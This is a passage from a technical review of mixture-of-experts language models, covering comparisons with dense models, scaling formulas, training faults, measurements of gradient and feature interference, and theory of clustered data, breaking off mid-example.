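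With new text, the MoE model beat the dense one on 12 of the 16 benchmarks despite using about half the compute. With repeated text, it won on four and tied on one. The MoE model's MMLU score fell from 32.92% to 24.57%, about the 25% expected from guessing on questions with four possible answers. The loss alone would not have revealed this drop, because repetition made it just 1% worse.

The model may well have lost facts that appear only in the omitted text, although its Chinese scores did not fall. The team reports that reasoning held up better than knowledge and even improved after fine-tuning, but that improvement comes entirely from MuSR. Scores on the other two reasoning benchmarks fell. The published scores also leave out the equal-compute dense model, so we can't tell from them which model answers more questions correctly when all three resources are equal.

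### Adding stored parameters and cutting up a dense block

*Slicing and Dicing* covers many more designs at smaller sizes, with more than 2,000 runs on models of 10 to 300 million active parameters and up to 6.6 billion total parameters. Experts ranged from the full width of the dense feed-forward network down to 1/64 of it, and each layer had between 2 and 1,024 experts. The combined width of the active experts always equalled that of one dense network, so every comparison was matched-active. Models trained on about 20 tokens per active parameter.

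Adding experts lowered the loss, and so did widening them while keeping their number fixed. Both changes increase the number of stored parameters. From 50 million active parameters upwards, even poor MoE designs often beat the dense baseline. The best expert width was a quarter to a half of the dense width at 50 million active parameters, and an eighth or less at 300 million. Running one full-width expert per token did worse than the trend predicted. Li, Rothermel and colleagues suspect that the router then learns badly, because each token corrects the score of only one expert.

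At 10 and 20 million active parameters, MoE models did worse than dense models in short runs but beat them on the same mixture of text when trained longer. No expert size or balancing setting made up for the short runs. The 10-million models first trained on only 200 million tokens. In a layer that stores 64 times the feed-forward weights it runs, each expert weight trains on an average of one token in 64, or about 3 million tokens here. The longer runs used 4 billion tokens at the 10-million size and 2 billion at the 20-million size. They took about as much compute as the 50-million runs, and the gains followed much the same pattern.

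One table conflicts with the paper's other results. It compares models with 50 million active parameters across five random seeds. The dense model had an average loss of 5.38, against 5.70 for an MoE model, and did better on all 11 language-modelling test sets. Loss varied by only about 0.02 between seeds, so chance doesn't explain the gap. One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that the column labels were swapped.

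The study tested a divided dense block with the same parameter count as the undivided one, which gives evidence about why the MoE models won. An MoE layer differs from a dense one in several ways: it divides the feed-forward network into smaller ones, weights their outputs, stores more of them than it runs, and picks some for each token. The team kept only the first two changes. They divided the block into two, four or eight parts and ran all of them on every token, with either equal weights or weights from a learned scoring function. If MoE models won because several small networks learn better than one big one, the divided block should have beaten the undivided one, but it did worse at every size.

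This supports the rival account, in which the gain comes from storing more parameters, because it rules out another explanation that also has nothing to do with the data. But it doesn't rule out the mixed-data hypothesis. In the divided block, all kinds of text still share all the weights, as in a dense model, so the experiment didn't test the effect of sending different text to different weights. Testing that would require comparing two models with the same extra storage, one that assigns tokens to experts by content and one that assigns them arbitrarily.

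Clark, de las Casas and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained models with three kinds of router in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*. One of them, called hashing, learns nothing. It divides the token's number in the vocabulary by the number of experts and uses the remainder to choose the expert, so with 64 experts, token number 130 always goes to expert 2. Models with this fixed rule still beat dense models with the same active size. A learned router that also balances the load did better than hashing at every size. Part of the gain over dense models therefore needs no learned division of the data, and better routing could explain the rest. Hashing isn't fully arbitrary, however, because a given token always goes to the same expert, which can learn to handle it.

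### From one token budget to many

Clark and colleagues also wrote down the first general formula for how the gain changes with size. They trained 168 models, including dense ones, with 2 to 512 experts and up to 200 billion total parameters. With L for the loss, N for the active parameters and Ê for the number of experts (adjusted so that the effect levels off at very low and very high counts), the formula is:

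$$\log L = a \log N + b \log \hat{E} + c \, \log N \, \log \hat{E} + d$$

The effect of extra experts depends on b + c log N, where N is the number of active parameters and the logarithm is base 10. For the best of the three routers, b is −0.108 and c is 0.009. At 100 million active parameters the sum is −0.036, so ten times as many experts cut the loss by about 8%. At a billion it is −0.027, and the cut is about 6%. The sum reaches zero near 10¹² parameters, or at 937 billion with unrounded coefficients, and by this formula routing no longer helps beyond that size. For the other two routers, the limits are 85 and 83 billion.

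Clark and colleagues trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens. A model with 15 million active parameters got about 8,700 tokens per parameter, but one with 937 billion would get only 0.14. Their formula therefore combines the effect of size with the effect of too little training. They warned that the limits depend heavily on the number of training tokens and would rise with more tokens.

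Ludziejewski and colleagues made the token count D a variable of its own:

$$L = \frac{A_E}{N^{p_E}} + \frac{B_E}{D^{q_E}} + c$$

N is again the number of active parameters, and the values of A, B, p and q change with the number of experts E. The first term is the loss from the model's limited size, and the second is the loss from limited training text. The constant c is the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The formula's typical error was 0.004 on 30 well-trained runs that the team had kept out of the fit. In this formula, the benefit of experts grows with the number of tokens, and the apparent size limit depends on the compute budget. For a given compute budget, the best MoE model has fewer active parameters and trains on more tokens than the best dense model, so training an MoE model on the token count that is best for a dense one understates the gain.

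The team turned their results at equal memory into a rule of thumb. An MoE model with E experts per layer, for E up to eight, beats a dense model with the same total parameters if it trains on E times as many tokens. For example, if the best dense model with 1.1 billion parameters trains on 8 billion tokens, an MoE model of the same total size would beat it with two experts and 16 billion tokens, or with four experts and 32 billion. The rule is deliberately cautious and calls for more tokens than equal compute would allow.

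Their training text came from one source, a heavily filtered collection of educational web pages. MoE models can therefore beat dense models of equal total size without a deliberate mixture of code, mathematics and prose. This makes the StepFun result, which used a corpus of about 80% English web text, weaker evidence for the mixed-data hypothesis. Web pages vary a great deal, though, so neither study rules the hypothesis out.

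### Faults that can spoil the comparison

Some training faults lower the measured gain and others raise it. Most leave traces in the training records, which an experimenter can check before drawing conclusions about the data.

Routing collapse is the uneven routing that the load-balancing loss is meant to prevent. It gets worse as training continues, because the few experts that receive tokens improve and the router then picks them even more often. A model that has 64 experts but trains only 16 can in effect store no more than a model with 16, so it will look as though extra experts don't help. The simplest sign of collapse is a high load imbalance, which is the load of the busiest expert divided by the average load. Perfect balance gives 1, and a router that picks the same eight of 64 experts for every token gives 8.

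In *Slicing and Dicing*, the weakest balancing penalty, with a weight of 0.0001 and no other correction, gave higher imbalance and the worst models. A second method adjusts each expert's score by a small fixed step, depending on how heavily the expert is used. In layers with many experts, a step of 0.001 made the imbalance much worse and damaged quality. The average routing weight in a layer of 1,024 experts is about 0.001, so a single step is as large as a typical score. At 128 experts or fewer, no setting was clearly the best, so the choice matters less in small layers.

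Dropped tokens are a related problem. Many systems give each expert a fixed capacity, often twice the load it would have if routing were even. Suppose 1,000 tokens are each routed to one of ten experts, and each expert can process 200. If 350 tokens are routed to the same expert, the extra 150 go to another expert or skip the layer. A model that drops tokens does less computation than its active size suggests. An evaluator can detect this by measuring the share of dropped tokens, or by raising the capacity and checking whether the loss changes. Ludziejewski and colleagues raised the capacity in evaluation so that no tokens were dropped, although their models could still drop tokens in training. In *Slicing and Dicing*, software that never drops tokens gave equal or better results at every scale, but the advantage faded at the highest expert counts.

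Undertraining can hurt either model. Because each expert trains on only a share of the tokens, a short run usually hurts the MoE model more, as it did at 10 and 20 million active parameters. If the MoE model's gain over the dense model is still growing with the token budget when the run ends, that is a sign the MoE model is undertrained. When the two models have equal total size and equal compute, the dense model can be the undertrained one, since it gets far fewer tokens. In the StepFun runs at 2 billion parameters, raising the dense model's tokens from 65 to 114 billion improved its score by 0.0113, almost twice the margin by which it had lost. Reporting the gain at several token budgets shows whether the same model wins at each.

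A poorly chosen learning rate, which sets the size of training steps, is harder to see. Li, Rothermel and colleagues tried five rates between 0.0001 and 0.01 and found that the best one depended on the numbers of active and total parameters. They still used 0.0004 for every model, which was close to the best for their larger ones, because tuning each model separately would have taken too much compute and added noise to the trends. This makes the trends easier to compare but leaves some pairs, especially the small ones, imperfectly tuned.

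Ludziejewski and colleagues fitted a rule for the best rate instead, where N is the number of active parameters outside the word tables and E is the number of experts:

$$\text{LR} = \exp(8.39 - 0.81 \ln N - 0.25 \ln E)$$

For a model with a billion active parameters, the learning-rate rule gives about 0.00023 if the model is dense, 0.00013 if it has 8 experts and 0.000095 if it has 32. When the team left the number of experts out of the rule and extrapolated to 32 experts, the MoE models could do worse. A comparison that matches active parameters but reuses the dense model's learning rate may therefore understate the gain from MoE.

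The StepFun team set learning rates and batch sizes with a rule that, by their account, depends only on total parameters and tokens. The rule should therefore have given the MoE and dense models the same values, but at 2 billion parameters and 114 billion tokens, the MoE models trained with a learning rate of 0.0020 and batches of 672 sequences, while the dense model trained with 0.0010 and batches of 448. The lower rate may have been right for the dense model, since the formula of Ludziejewski and colleagues also gives a dense model about half the rate of an MoE model with the same total size. Still, the margin is only 1.3%, so a sweep of learning rates for the dense baseline would be worthwhile. Li and colleagues list only two dense runs at each size, compared with dozens of MoE runs, so there were many more chances to improve the MoE design.

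Published recipes contradict one another on these choices. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that models with shared experts do significantly better than models without them. *Slicing and Dicing* found shared experts to be neutral or harmful in every setting. In the StepFun runs, a shared expert lowered the training loss from 1.6752 to 1.6712 in one layout and raised it from 1.6697 to 1.6766 in another. Li, Rothermel and colleagues suspect the disagreement comes from formulas fitted too closely to one range of sizes. A recipe copied from a much larger model can therefore handicap a small MoE model in a test of mixed data, so a short search at the scale of the test is safer.

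## Measuring interference in a shared network

A fair comparison can show that an MoE model beats a dense one, but not why. Testing the interference claim requires measuring the two kinds of interference separately. Researchers measure gradient interference by comparing the tasks' gradients during training, and representational interference by comparing the directions in which the trained network stores its features. Either can occur without the other. For example, two tasks' gradients may agree at every training step while the network still stores their features in overlapping directions.

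### Comparing gradients

A task's gradient has one number for each weight, which is the rate at which the task's loss rises as that weight increases. A training step moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction. Let g_i and g_j be the gradients of tasks i and j. If a step of size α follows task j alone, the loss on task i changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_i \approx -\alpha \, g_i \cdot g_j$$

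*Recon* (2023), a paper on multi-task learning, uses this approximation, which holds for small steps. The dot product g_i · g_j multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. If it is negative, a step for task j raises the loss on task i. Dividing by the lengths of the two gradients gives their cosine:

$$\cos(g_i, g_j) = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_i\| \, \|g_j\|}$$

The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when their cosine is negative, and *Recon* uses the same definition.

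Suppose two tasks share two weights and have the gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2). The dot product is 1 − 4 = −3 and each gradient has length √5, so the cosine similarity is −3/5 = −0.6. A gradient descent step on the first task with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers that task's loss by about 0.5 and raises the second task's loss by about 0.3.

Training on mixed batches, however, averages the tasks' gradients instead of following one task at a time. Here the average is (1, 0), and a step of size 0.1 along it lowers both losses by 0.1, so both tasks improve, though more slowly than they would alone. *PiKE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a Google study of data mixing, defines a conflict differently, as a task gradient that opposes the overall direction of training. The two tasks in the example don't conflict by that definition, so a reported conflict rate means little unless the definition is given.

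The cosine also does not depend on the size of the gradients. If the second gradient is three times as long, (3, −6), the cosine is still −0.6, but the average becomes (2, −2), and following it raises the first task's loss by 0.2. *Gradient Surgery* argues that removing conflict helps when one task's gradient is much larger than the other's and the loss surface curves sharply. Its method, PCGrad, subtracts from each gradient the part that points against the other. With the longer second gradient, this changes the average to (3.2, −0.8), which lowers both losses. With the original gradients, it gives (1.6, 0), a longer step in the same direction as before.

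Measured interference also depends on the stage of training. Take a single weight θ and two tasks with the losses ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ + 1)². At θ = 10 the gradients are 9 and 11, so their cosine is 1. Training on both tasks brings θ to 0, the best compromise, where the gradients are −1 and 1 and the cosine is −1. When training on two equally weighted tasks converges, their gradients sum to zero, so they are either both zero or exactly opposite. Early measurements can therefore miss a conflict that matters for the final loss. A larger network might have weights that are best for both tasks, in which case the conflict need never appear.

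Researchers estimate gradients from batches, and batch noise pulls the measured cosines towards zero. If the noise in each estimate is about as large as the true gradient, two batches from the same task will have a cosine of about 0.5 instead of 1, and a true cosine of −0.6 between tasks will appear as about −0.3. Measuring the cosine between two batches of the same task shows how large this effect is.

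### Measuring how one task affects another

Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Uni-Perceiver-MoE*, measured interference in a model that handles images and text with the same weights. They estimated how much the loss on task i falls after a step of fixed length λ along task j's gradient, then divided by the fall after an equally long step on task i itself:

$$\Delta_j L_i \approx \lambda \, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{g_j}{\|g_j\|} \cdot g_i\right], \qquad \mathcal{I}_{i,j} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\Delta_j L_i}{\Delta_i L_i}\right]$$

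Here 𝔼 stands for an average over batches. A value of 1 means that a step on task j helps task i as much as a step on task i would, and a negative value means that it does harm. Zhu and colleagues took 100 batches from each of three tasks: classifying images, filling in masked words in text, and captioning images. These are their values for the feed-forward layers of an early block and a late one:

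| Loss measured on | Step taken on | Block 4 | Block 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Masked words | −0.57 | −2.91 |
| Image classification | Captioning | 1.29 | −2.45 |
| Masked words | Image classification | 0.07 | −1.65 |
| Masked words | Captioning | 0.68 | −1.05 |
| Captioning | Image classification | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| Captioning | Masked words | 0.01 | 0.19 |

Captioning helped both of the other tasks in the early block but harmed both in the late block, where five of the six values were negative. A measurement from a single layer can therefore misrepresent the whole network. The pattern also suggests that separate experts would be most useful in late layers, where the tasks have different aims.

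The sizes of the values are harder to trust. With exact gradients, the step length cancels out and the metric reduces to the cosine, which is −0.6 in the example above and cannot go below −1. A value of −2.91 must come from variation between batches. When the gradients from two batches of the same task barely align, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio becomes large. Exact gradients would also give the same value in both directions, but in block 12 captioning appears to harm the masked-word task (−1.05) while the masked-word task appears to help captioning (0.19). The broad change between the early and the late block is more believable than any single entry.

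Accuracy gives a more direct estimate of how much sharing weights reduces performance. A small version of the model classified 68.3% of ImageNet validation images correctly when tasks shared all weights, and 73.5% when each task had its own. An ordinary MoE version, which routes using only the token, reached 72.7%, recovering most of the difference. Routing by task label reached 73.2%, and routing by a short description of the task and the token reached 73.3%. The results for masked words followed the same order, with perplexity falling from 5.86 with shared weights to 4.96 with token routing and 4.48 with separate weights.

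Those gaps reflect both interference and model size, because the MoE models and the separate models hold more weights in training than the shared one. In the versions that route by task or description, every token of a given kind uses the same experts, so a developer can merge those experts into one matrix after training. A larger version of the image classifier then has 86 million parameters whether or not it was trained with experts, and training with experts raises its accuracy from 79.2% to 80.3%. The sizes match only if the classifier is all that's needed, because keeping every task requires storing more weights.

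### What separate experts do to the conflict

If two tasks use different experts, each task's gradient is zero on the other's expert. For example, if the two tasks with the earlier gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2) each have their own two-weight expert, their gradients over the layer's four weights become (1, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −2). The dot product is zero, so a small step on these weights for one task doesn't change the other's loss. Separate experts also stop tasks from helping each other. Two tasks with the gradients (1, 2) and (2, 1) have a cosine of 0.8 in shared weights, and sending them to separate experts reduces that to zero. Routing is useful only if the conflict it removes would do more harm than the lost cooperation would do good.

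Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model for All Tasks*, worked out the general case for a model that plays video games by planning ahead. They define conflict as the cosine with its sign reversed, and let G be the largest conflict that two tasks can have on any single expert. With one active expert per input, tasks that use different experts have almost no conflict within the layer. If every task goes to the same expert, the conflict can be as large as G again, as in a dense layer. In general the bound depends on how much the tasks' choices overlap. If task i picks evenly from a experts, task j from b experts, and U experts are on both lists, the expected conflict is at most about

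$$G \cdot \frac{U}{ab}$$

Two tasks that each use four experts and share one of them would have a bound of G/16.

The bound is much weaker early in training, when the router has learned nothing and picks experts more or less at random. With eight tasks and eight experts, the chance that at least two tasks land on the same expert is then 99.8%, so the guarantee for the whole set of tasks is hardly better than for a dense layer. The stronger bound for later in training assumes that the tasks' inputs form distinct clusters and that the router finds them.

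Pu and colleagues trained two versions of the same transformer on eight Atari games, one with dense layers and one with MoE layers that had eight routed experts and one shared expert. At each point where they measured conflict, they recorded the worst conflict between any two games, because an average can hide one pair that conflicts badly. The MoE version had less conflict in the MoE layers and at their input, but about as much as the dense version at the output of the image encoder, which all the games still share.

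Within the MoE layers, the routed experts had almost no conflict, and the shared expert had even more than the layer as a whole. Part of that difference arises because the whole-layer cosine also counts weights that the tasks don't share. Suppose the gradients on the shared expert are again (1, 2) and (1, −2), and each task also has a gradient of length √5 on its own expert. The dot product over the layer is still −3, but each gradient now has length √10, so the cosine is −0.3 instead of −0.6, although the conflict on the shared weights hasn't changed. If an evaluator reports only the whole-layer cosine, adding weights that the tasks don't share can make an MoE model look less conflicted.

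On 26 Atari games, the full system had a higher mean score than the dense multi-task model but the same median. Its mean was 0.39, on a scale where 1 is human performance, compared with 0.31 for the dense model and 0.38 for separate models trained on one game each. The median was 0.16 for both multi-task models and 0.21 for the separate ones. The full system also had a different image encoder, although replacing the dense layers with experts gave the largest gain when the team tested its design changes one by one on eight games.

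Gradients can conflict within a single task. In *MENTOR*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained simulated and real robots from camera images, using a policy network with either a dense or an MoE core. One simulated task, Assembly, is to pick up a ring and fit it over a pillar. They divided it into four stages: grasp, move, assemble and release. In the dense network, the gradient for grasping conflicted with those for the other stages. Huang and colleagues suggest that reaching for the ring can take the arm further from the pillar, so the reward for one stage works against the reward for another. In the MoE network, the gradients for every pair of stages had a positive cosine similarity.

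This complicates the use of a uniform dataset as a control, because parts of a single task or text source can produce conflicting weight updates. If an MoE model gains on a corpus that looks uniform, conflict within that corpus is a possible reason, as is extra storage.

Huang and colleagues also trained on five tasks with opposite aims, such as opening and closing a drawer. The dense network succeeded in every closing task but in only 82% of attempts at opening, and its gradients for the two kinds of task conflicted. The MoE network succeeded every time, and the cosines between its gradients for the two kinds of task were positive. They were not zero because the network ran four of its 16 experts at a time, and the opening and closing tasks used some of the same ones. In *Mixture-of-Experts Meets In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a robot had to reach goals in different quadrants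 of a plane, and the cosine between opposite quadrants went from strongly negative in the dense model to near zero with experts. Conflict can fall because tasks stop sharing weights or because the weights they still share serve them both. Checking which experts each task uses shows which of these happened.

In these robot studies, lower conflict came with better performance, but using experts changed several things at once. On three real robot tasks, replacing the experts in Huang and colleagues' full system with a dense network cut the average success rate from 83% to 59%. The conflict measurements can't show how much of that drop was due to conflict.

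### Measuring overlap between features

Representational interference concerns how a network stores information. Interpretability researchers often treat a feature, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in the space of a network's internal vectors. If each vector has 1,000 numbers, at most 1,000 directions can be at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store many more features than that by letting the directions overlap slightly, which works as long as few features are active at the same time.

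The small network that researchers use to study this is an autoencoder, which squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then tries to rebuild it. Each input x is a list of n feature strengths, most of them zero. A matrix W compresses it to m numbers, and the same matrix turned on its side expands it again:

$$h = W x, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, b is a learned offset, and the loss is the squared difference between x and x′. Column i of W is the direction that stores feature i. The Gram matrix, WᵀW, holds the dot product of every pair of columns. Its diagonal entries show how strongly the network stores each feature, and its off-diagonal entries show how much each pair of features overlaps.

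Three features can fit into two dimensions if their directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each pair then has a dot product of −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with strength 0.8, the rebuilt values before ReLU are (0.8, −0.4, −0.4), and ReLU turns them into the correct (0.8, 0, 0). If the first two are both active at 0.8, the result is (0.4, 0.4, 0), half the correct values. When each feature is active 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in only about 3% of inputs. A network that kept its directions at right angles could store only two of the three features and would miss the third in 10% of inputs, so overlap is the better choice here despite the interference it causes.

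*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* extends the autoencoder to experts. Each expert has its own matrix and a narrower middle layer, and a router picks which experts rebuild the input. In one comparison with 20 possible features, a dense network with six dimensions represented about 10 features, while an MoE network with three experts of two dimensions each represented about 8. Any two features could overlap in the dense network's Gram matrix, but the overlaps in the MoE network formed separate blocks, one for each expert, so features in different experts did not interfere. With six features, for example, 15 pairs could overlap in a dense network, but only six could if two experts held three features each.

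The team measured overlap as the number of features per dimension. For a dense network, this is the sum of all squared weights in W divided by m, the number of dimensions. Since a fully stored feature has a column of length 1, the sum is roughly the number of features stored. Ten features in six dimensions give about 1.7, and any value above 1 means that the features must overlap. For MoE networks, the team averaged this value across the experts, weighted by how much the router uses each one. Eight features across three two-dimensional experts give about 1.3.

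The team's larger networks had 100 features to store, and the MoE versions divided the dense network's 20 dimensions among their experts. Features per dimension fell as the number of experts rose, and stayed close to 1 in the MoE networks. However, the formula averages with gating weights and then divides by k, the number of active experts. If the weights already sum to one, as rescaled weights do, this division lowers the figure for networks that run two or five experts even if their features overlap just as much. The Gram matrices give firmer evidence that experts confine interference.

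The dense network still had a lower loss, by about 0.03 to 0.08 at every level of sparsity, and the gap closed as the number of experts rose. The team attributes the dense network's advantage to superposition, because overlapping directions let it store more features. It was the same total size as the MoE networks, but it could use all 20 dimensions on every input, while the MoE networks used only four or five.

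The six-feature example shows how running only some of the experts raises the loss. Suppose two experts hold three features each and only one expert runs. Whenever an input contains features from both groups, the network misses one group. If each feature is active independently 10% of the time, this happens in about 7% of inputs. It never happens if the two groups never occur together. The experiments used independent features, so the data had no natural groups, such as separate tasks, for an MoE network to exploit. They test whether experts reduce interference, but not whether mixed data make that reduction worthwhile.

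At equal active parameters, the result was the opposite. In very small networks with two or three features, the loss fell as the team added experts while keeping one active. But each added expert also adds storage, which could explain the improvement just as well as reduced interference.

The separation between experts was also incomplete. In 100 networks with 10 experts each, started from ordinary random weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts stored no features without overlap, and 387 stored exactly one. Experts tended to store most cleanly the features that their router rows favoured at the start. Some of the apparent specialisation may therefore depend on the random starting weights.

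In a transformer, every expert reads from the same token vector and adds its output to it, so features from different experts can still overlap there. The toy network has no such shared vector between layers, so its clean blocks overstate how well experts would separate features in a language model. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers who probe a trained model's experts can test only for the features they think of.

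Superposition is less well established in large models than in small ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes it as a hypothesis for large language models rather than an established fact. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are a common sign of superposition, but they can also arise when a network has room for every feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that researchers haven't measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model. Counting these neurons therefore doesn't measure interference in either a dense model or an MoE model.

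### Whether less interference means better results

For language models, the main objection to the gradient version of the claim is that there may be little conflict to remove. In *PiKE*, Li and colleagues trained a dense model with a billion parameters on six languages and one with 750 million parameters on English text from six domains. The cosine similarity between gradients from different languages seldom fell below −0.1, and was highest for related languages such as English and German. Between the English domains, it stayed mostly positive, starting high and declining during training, as it would if the tasks at first needed the same general skills. PCGrad performed about as well as mixing the data, since it changes nothing when gradients don't conflict.

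These measurements are the most relevant ones for comparing language models on mixed data, and they weaken the interference claim without ruling it out. A cosine for the whole network can average away a conflict in a few late layers, like the one Zhu and colleagues found, and batch noise may have moved the values closer to zero. Tasks can also harm each other by competing for capacity when the network is too small for everything in the mixture, even while their gradients look almost unrelated. This harm would shrink as the dense model grew, as the storage account also predicts.

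*Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) measured the share of conflicting gradient pairs in each pass through the training data and found that conflict did not correlate well with task performance. Methods that alter gradients to reduce conflict also did no better in practice than adding up the task losses. Similarly, when Pu and colleagues reweighted gradients in their Atari model, each training step took about 40% longer and results improved on only some games.

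A cheaper change to the network can produce the same low-conflict gradients as experts. Şuteu and Şerban (2025), in *Simplifying Multi-Task Architectures Through Task-Specific Normalization*, keep every feature-extracting weight shared and give each task only its own normalisation layers. Such a layer rescales each channel of numbers passing through the network to a standard range. In their version, the layer then multiplies channel c by a gate between 0 and 1 that task t has learned:

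$$\text{output}_c = \sigma(\gamma_{t,c}) \, \hat{x}_c, \qquad \sigma(\gamma) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma}}$$

Here x̂ is the rescaled value and γ is a single learned number per task and channel. Training can turn down the channels a task doesn't need, so two tasks can come to rely on different parts of the same network. The gates have a learning rate 100 times that of the other weights, so training can divide the channels among the tasks before the channels themselves have changed much.

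Early in training on a set of indoor scenes, about half of the gradient pairs conflicted in a fully shared network. With the gates, the cosines between gradients clustered around zero, though the network had no experts or router. On three tasks (labelling objects, estimating depth and estimating surface angles), the gated network did 6.9% better on average than separate networks for each task, with a third of their parameters. The fully shared network was almost the same size as the gated one but did only 1.1% better than the separate networks. Interference can therefore be real and hurt performance without experts being the best way to deal with it.

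The gated network also performed competitively with MoE models designed for several vision tasks. With a pretrained transformer, it scored best on three of five tasks: labelling objects, labelling body parts and finding the most prominent object. Mod-Squad, an MoE model, did better at estimating surface angles and finding edges. The gated network had 29 million parameters, compared with 42 to 55 million for the MoE models. But each task needs its own pass through much of the network, so it used 214 billion operations, about three times as many as MLoRE, the MoE model that used the fewest.

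This remedy only works if the network knows which task it is doing. A language model reading a web page has no such label, and a page may mix code, prose and a table. All the tasks in these experiments also use the same images as input. Şuteu and Şerban expect their method to work across different kinds of input, but they didn't test it there. A router can sort tokens without labels, which may be a better reason to use experts than a low cosine. For a mixture whose sources are known, though, a dense model with separate normalisation for each source would be a useful extra baseline. If it closed most of the gap to the MoE model, little of the gain would come from having whole experts.

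The best evidence that conflict matters in its own right comes from changing the router and leaving the experts alone. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Routing in Gradient Space*, added a training signal that rewards the router for sending examples with similar gradients to the same expert. For expert k, let G_k be the sum of the gradients assigned to it, weighted by the routing probabilities, and d_k its load. The reward is approximately

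$$\sum_k \frac{\|G_k\|^2}{d_k}$$

Gradients that agree add up to a long G_k, and gradients that conflict cancel. Suppose there are two experts and three gradients of length 1, with dot products of 0.9 (first and second), 0.2 (first and third) and 0.2 (second and third). The reward is 2.9 if the first two gradients share an expert and 2.2 for either of the other pairings, so it can favour one grouping even when no pair conflicts. Dividing by the load keeps the reward from rising simply because an expert receives more examples.

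The team fine-tuned pretrained language models on five mixtures, each of five to eight text-classification tasks. Accuracy was 1.07 percentage points higher than with a router trained only on the task loss, and 1.10 points higher when the pretrained weights stayed fixed. Ordinary load-balancing losses spread the examples more evenly but barely changed the mix of tasks in each expert's gradients. An even load therefore doesn't show that the experts have separated conflicting data.

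The routers being compared had the same experts to choose from, so extra storage can't explain the gain. The gain is modest, and it was measured on labelled classification tasks that the models had to learn together after pretraining, where conflict may be more common than in *PiKE*'s pretraining runs. Running the same test in pretraining, alongside a dense model of matched size, would show how much of the MoE gain on mixed text comes from keeping incompatible gradients apart.

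## Deciding whether the data have structure that routing can use

Separate experts can reduce interference only if the inputs fall into groups that need different computations and the router can tell those groups apart. Several mathematical studies construct synthetic data with known groups and prove which models can learn them. How far their results apply to text depends on how closely text resembles the synthetic data and how restricted the dense model in the proof is.

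### A dense network can do its own routing

Let x be a number between −1 and 1, with all values equally likely. Let c be a group label that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the target be y = c·x. The right answer is x in one group and −x in the other. A linear model that reads only x predicts a·x for some slope a, and its mean squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(c\,x - a\,x)^2\right] = \frac{1 + a^2}{3}$$

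The error is lowest at a = 0, so the best the linear model can do is predict zero for every input. Adding c as a second input doesn't help, because y is uncorrelated with c too. At a = 0 the two groups' gradients with respect to the slope point in exactly opposite directions, so they conflict as much as possible.

Two linear experts solve the problem exactly. One returns x, the other returns −x, and the router gives them the scores c and −c. (The winner's softmax weight is 0.88 for every input, so the experts can scale it away.)

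A dense network that reads x and c can also be exact, with one hidden layer of four ReLU units:

$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{relu}(x + c) - \text{relu}(c - x) + \text{relu}(-x - c) - \text{relu}(x - c)\right]$$

When c = +1, the first two units return x + 1 and 1 − x, half their difference is x, and the last two units return zero. When c = −1, the first two units return zero and the last two combine to give −x. Each group uses its own pair of units. ReLU units already compute conditionally, but a dense model still does the arithmetic for the units that return zero.

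The same trick works for any number of groups. Suppose x is a vector, group k needs the answer w_k·x, and no such answer is larger than B in size. Let z_k be 1 for inputs from group k and 0 otherwise. Then

$$y = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{relu}\big(w_k \cdot x + B(2z_k - 1)\big) - B$$

One unit per group is enough for the dense network. If the K weight vectors are linearly independent, fewer will not work, because the network's slope within any group is a combination of its units' weight vectors. The dense network therefore needs about as many weights as K linear experts, and it uses all of them on every input, while the MoE model runs one expert. A dense model with the same number of active parameters as the MoE model has too few units, and it loses by more as the number of groups grows. A dense model with the same total number of parameters can represent the answer exactly, so in this example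 heterogeneity hurts a dense model only when it has too little capacity.

Routing can also help when the data have no groups at all. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*, consider experts so simple that each returns a constant. The target can be any function on the unit cube in d dimensions that changes by at most L per unit of distance. With M experts, of which K run, the worst error is at most

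$$\frac{L\sqrt{d}}{2\,\lfloor (M/K)^{1/d} \rfloor}$$

For a function of one variable with L = 1, a single constant can be wrong by 0.5, and ten experts with one active reduce that bound to 0.05. The router does this by cutting a smooth curve into ten short pieces. In ten dimensions, halving the bound takes 1,024 times as many experts. A gain from routing therefore doesn't prove that the data contain separate tasks, since it may arise only because each expert is too simple to fit the whole function.

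### Clusters that a single network fails to learn

The formulas above show what a network can represent, but training might not find those weights. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning*, studied training on data with K clusters. Each input is a set of patches, like the pieces of an image, and each patch is a vector. Cluster k has a label direction v_k and a centre direction u_k, and all these directions are at right angles. An example from cluster k with label y (+1 or −1) contains:

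- a patch along y·v_k, which shows the label
- a patch along u_k, which shows the cluster
- a patch along plus or minus v_j, where j is another cluster and the sign is random
- patches of random noise

The patches have random strengths and come in random order. Two of them seem to indicate the label, and only the centre patch shows which one to trust.

The single network in the proof applies one function f to every patch and adds up the results. Consider four examples from two clusters, with all strengths equal to 1 and the noise left out:

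| Label | Patches |
|---|---|
| + | v₁, u₁, −v₂ |
| − | −v₁, u₁, v₂ |
| + | v₂, u₂, −v₁ |
| − | −v₂, u₂, v₁ |

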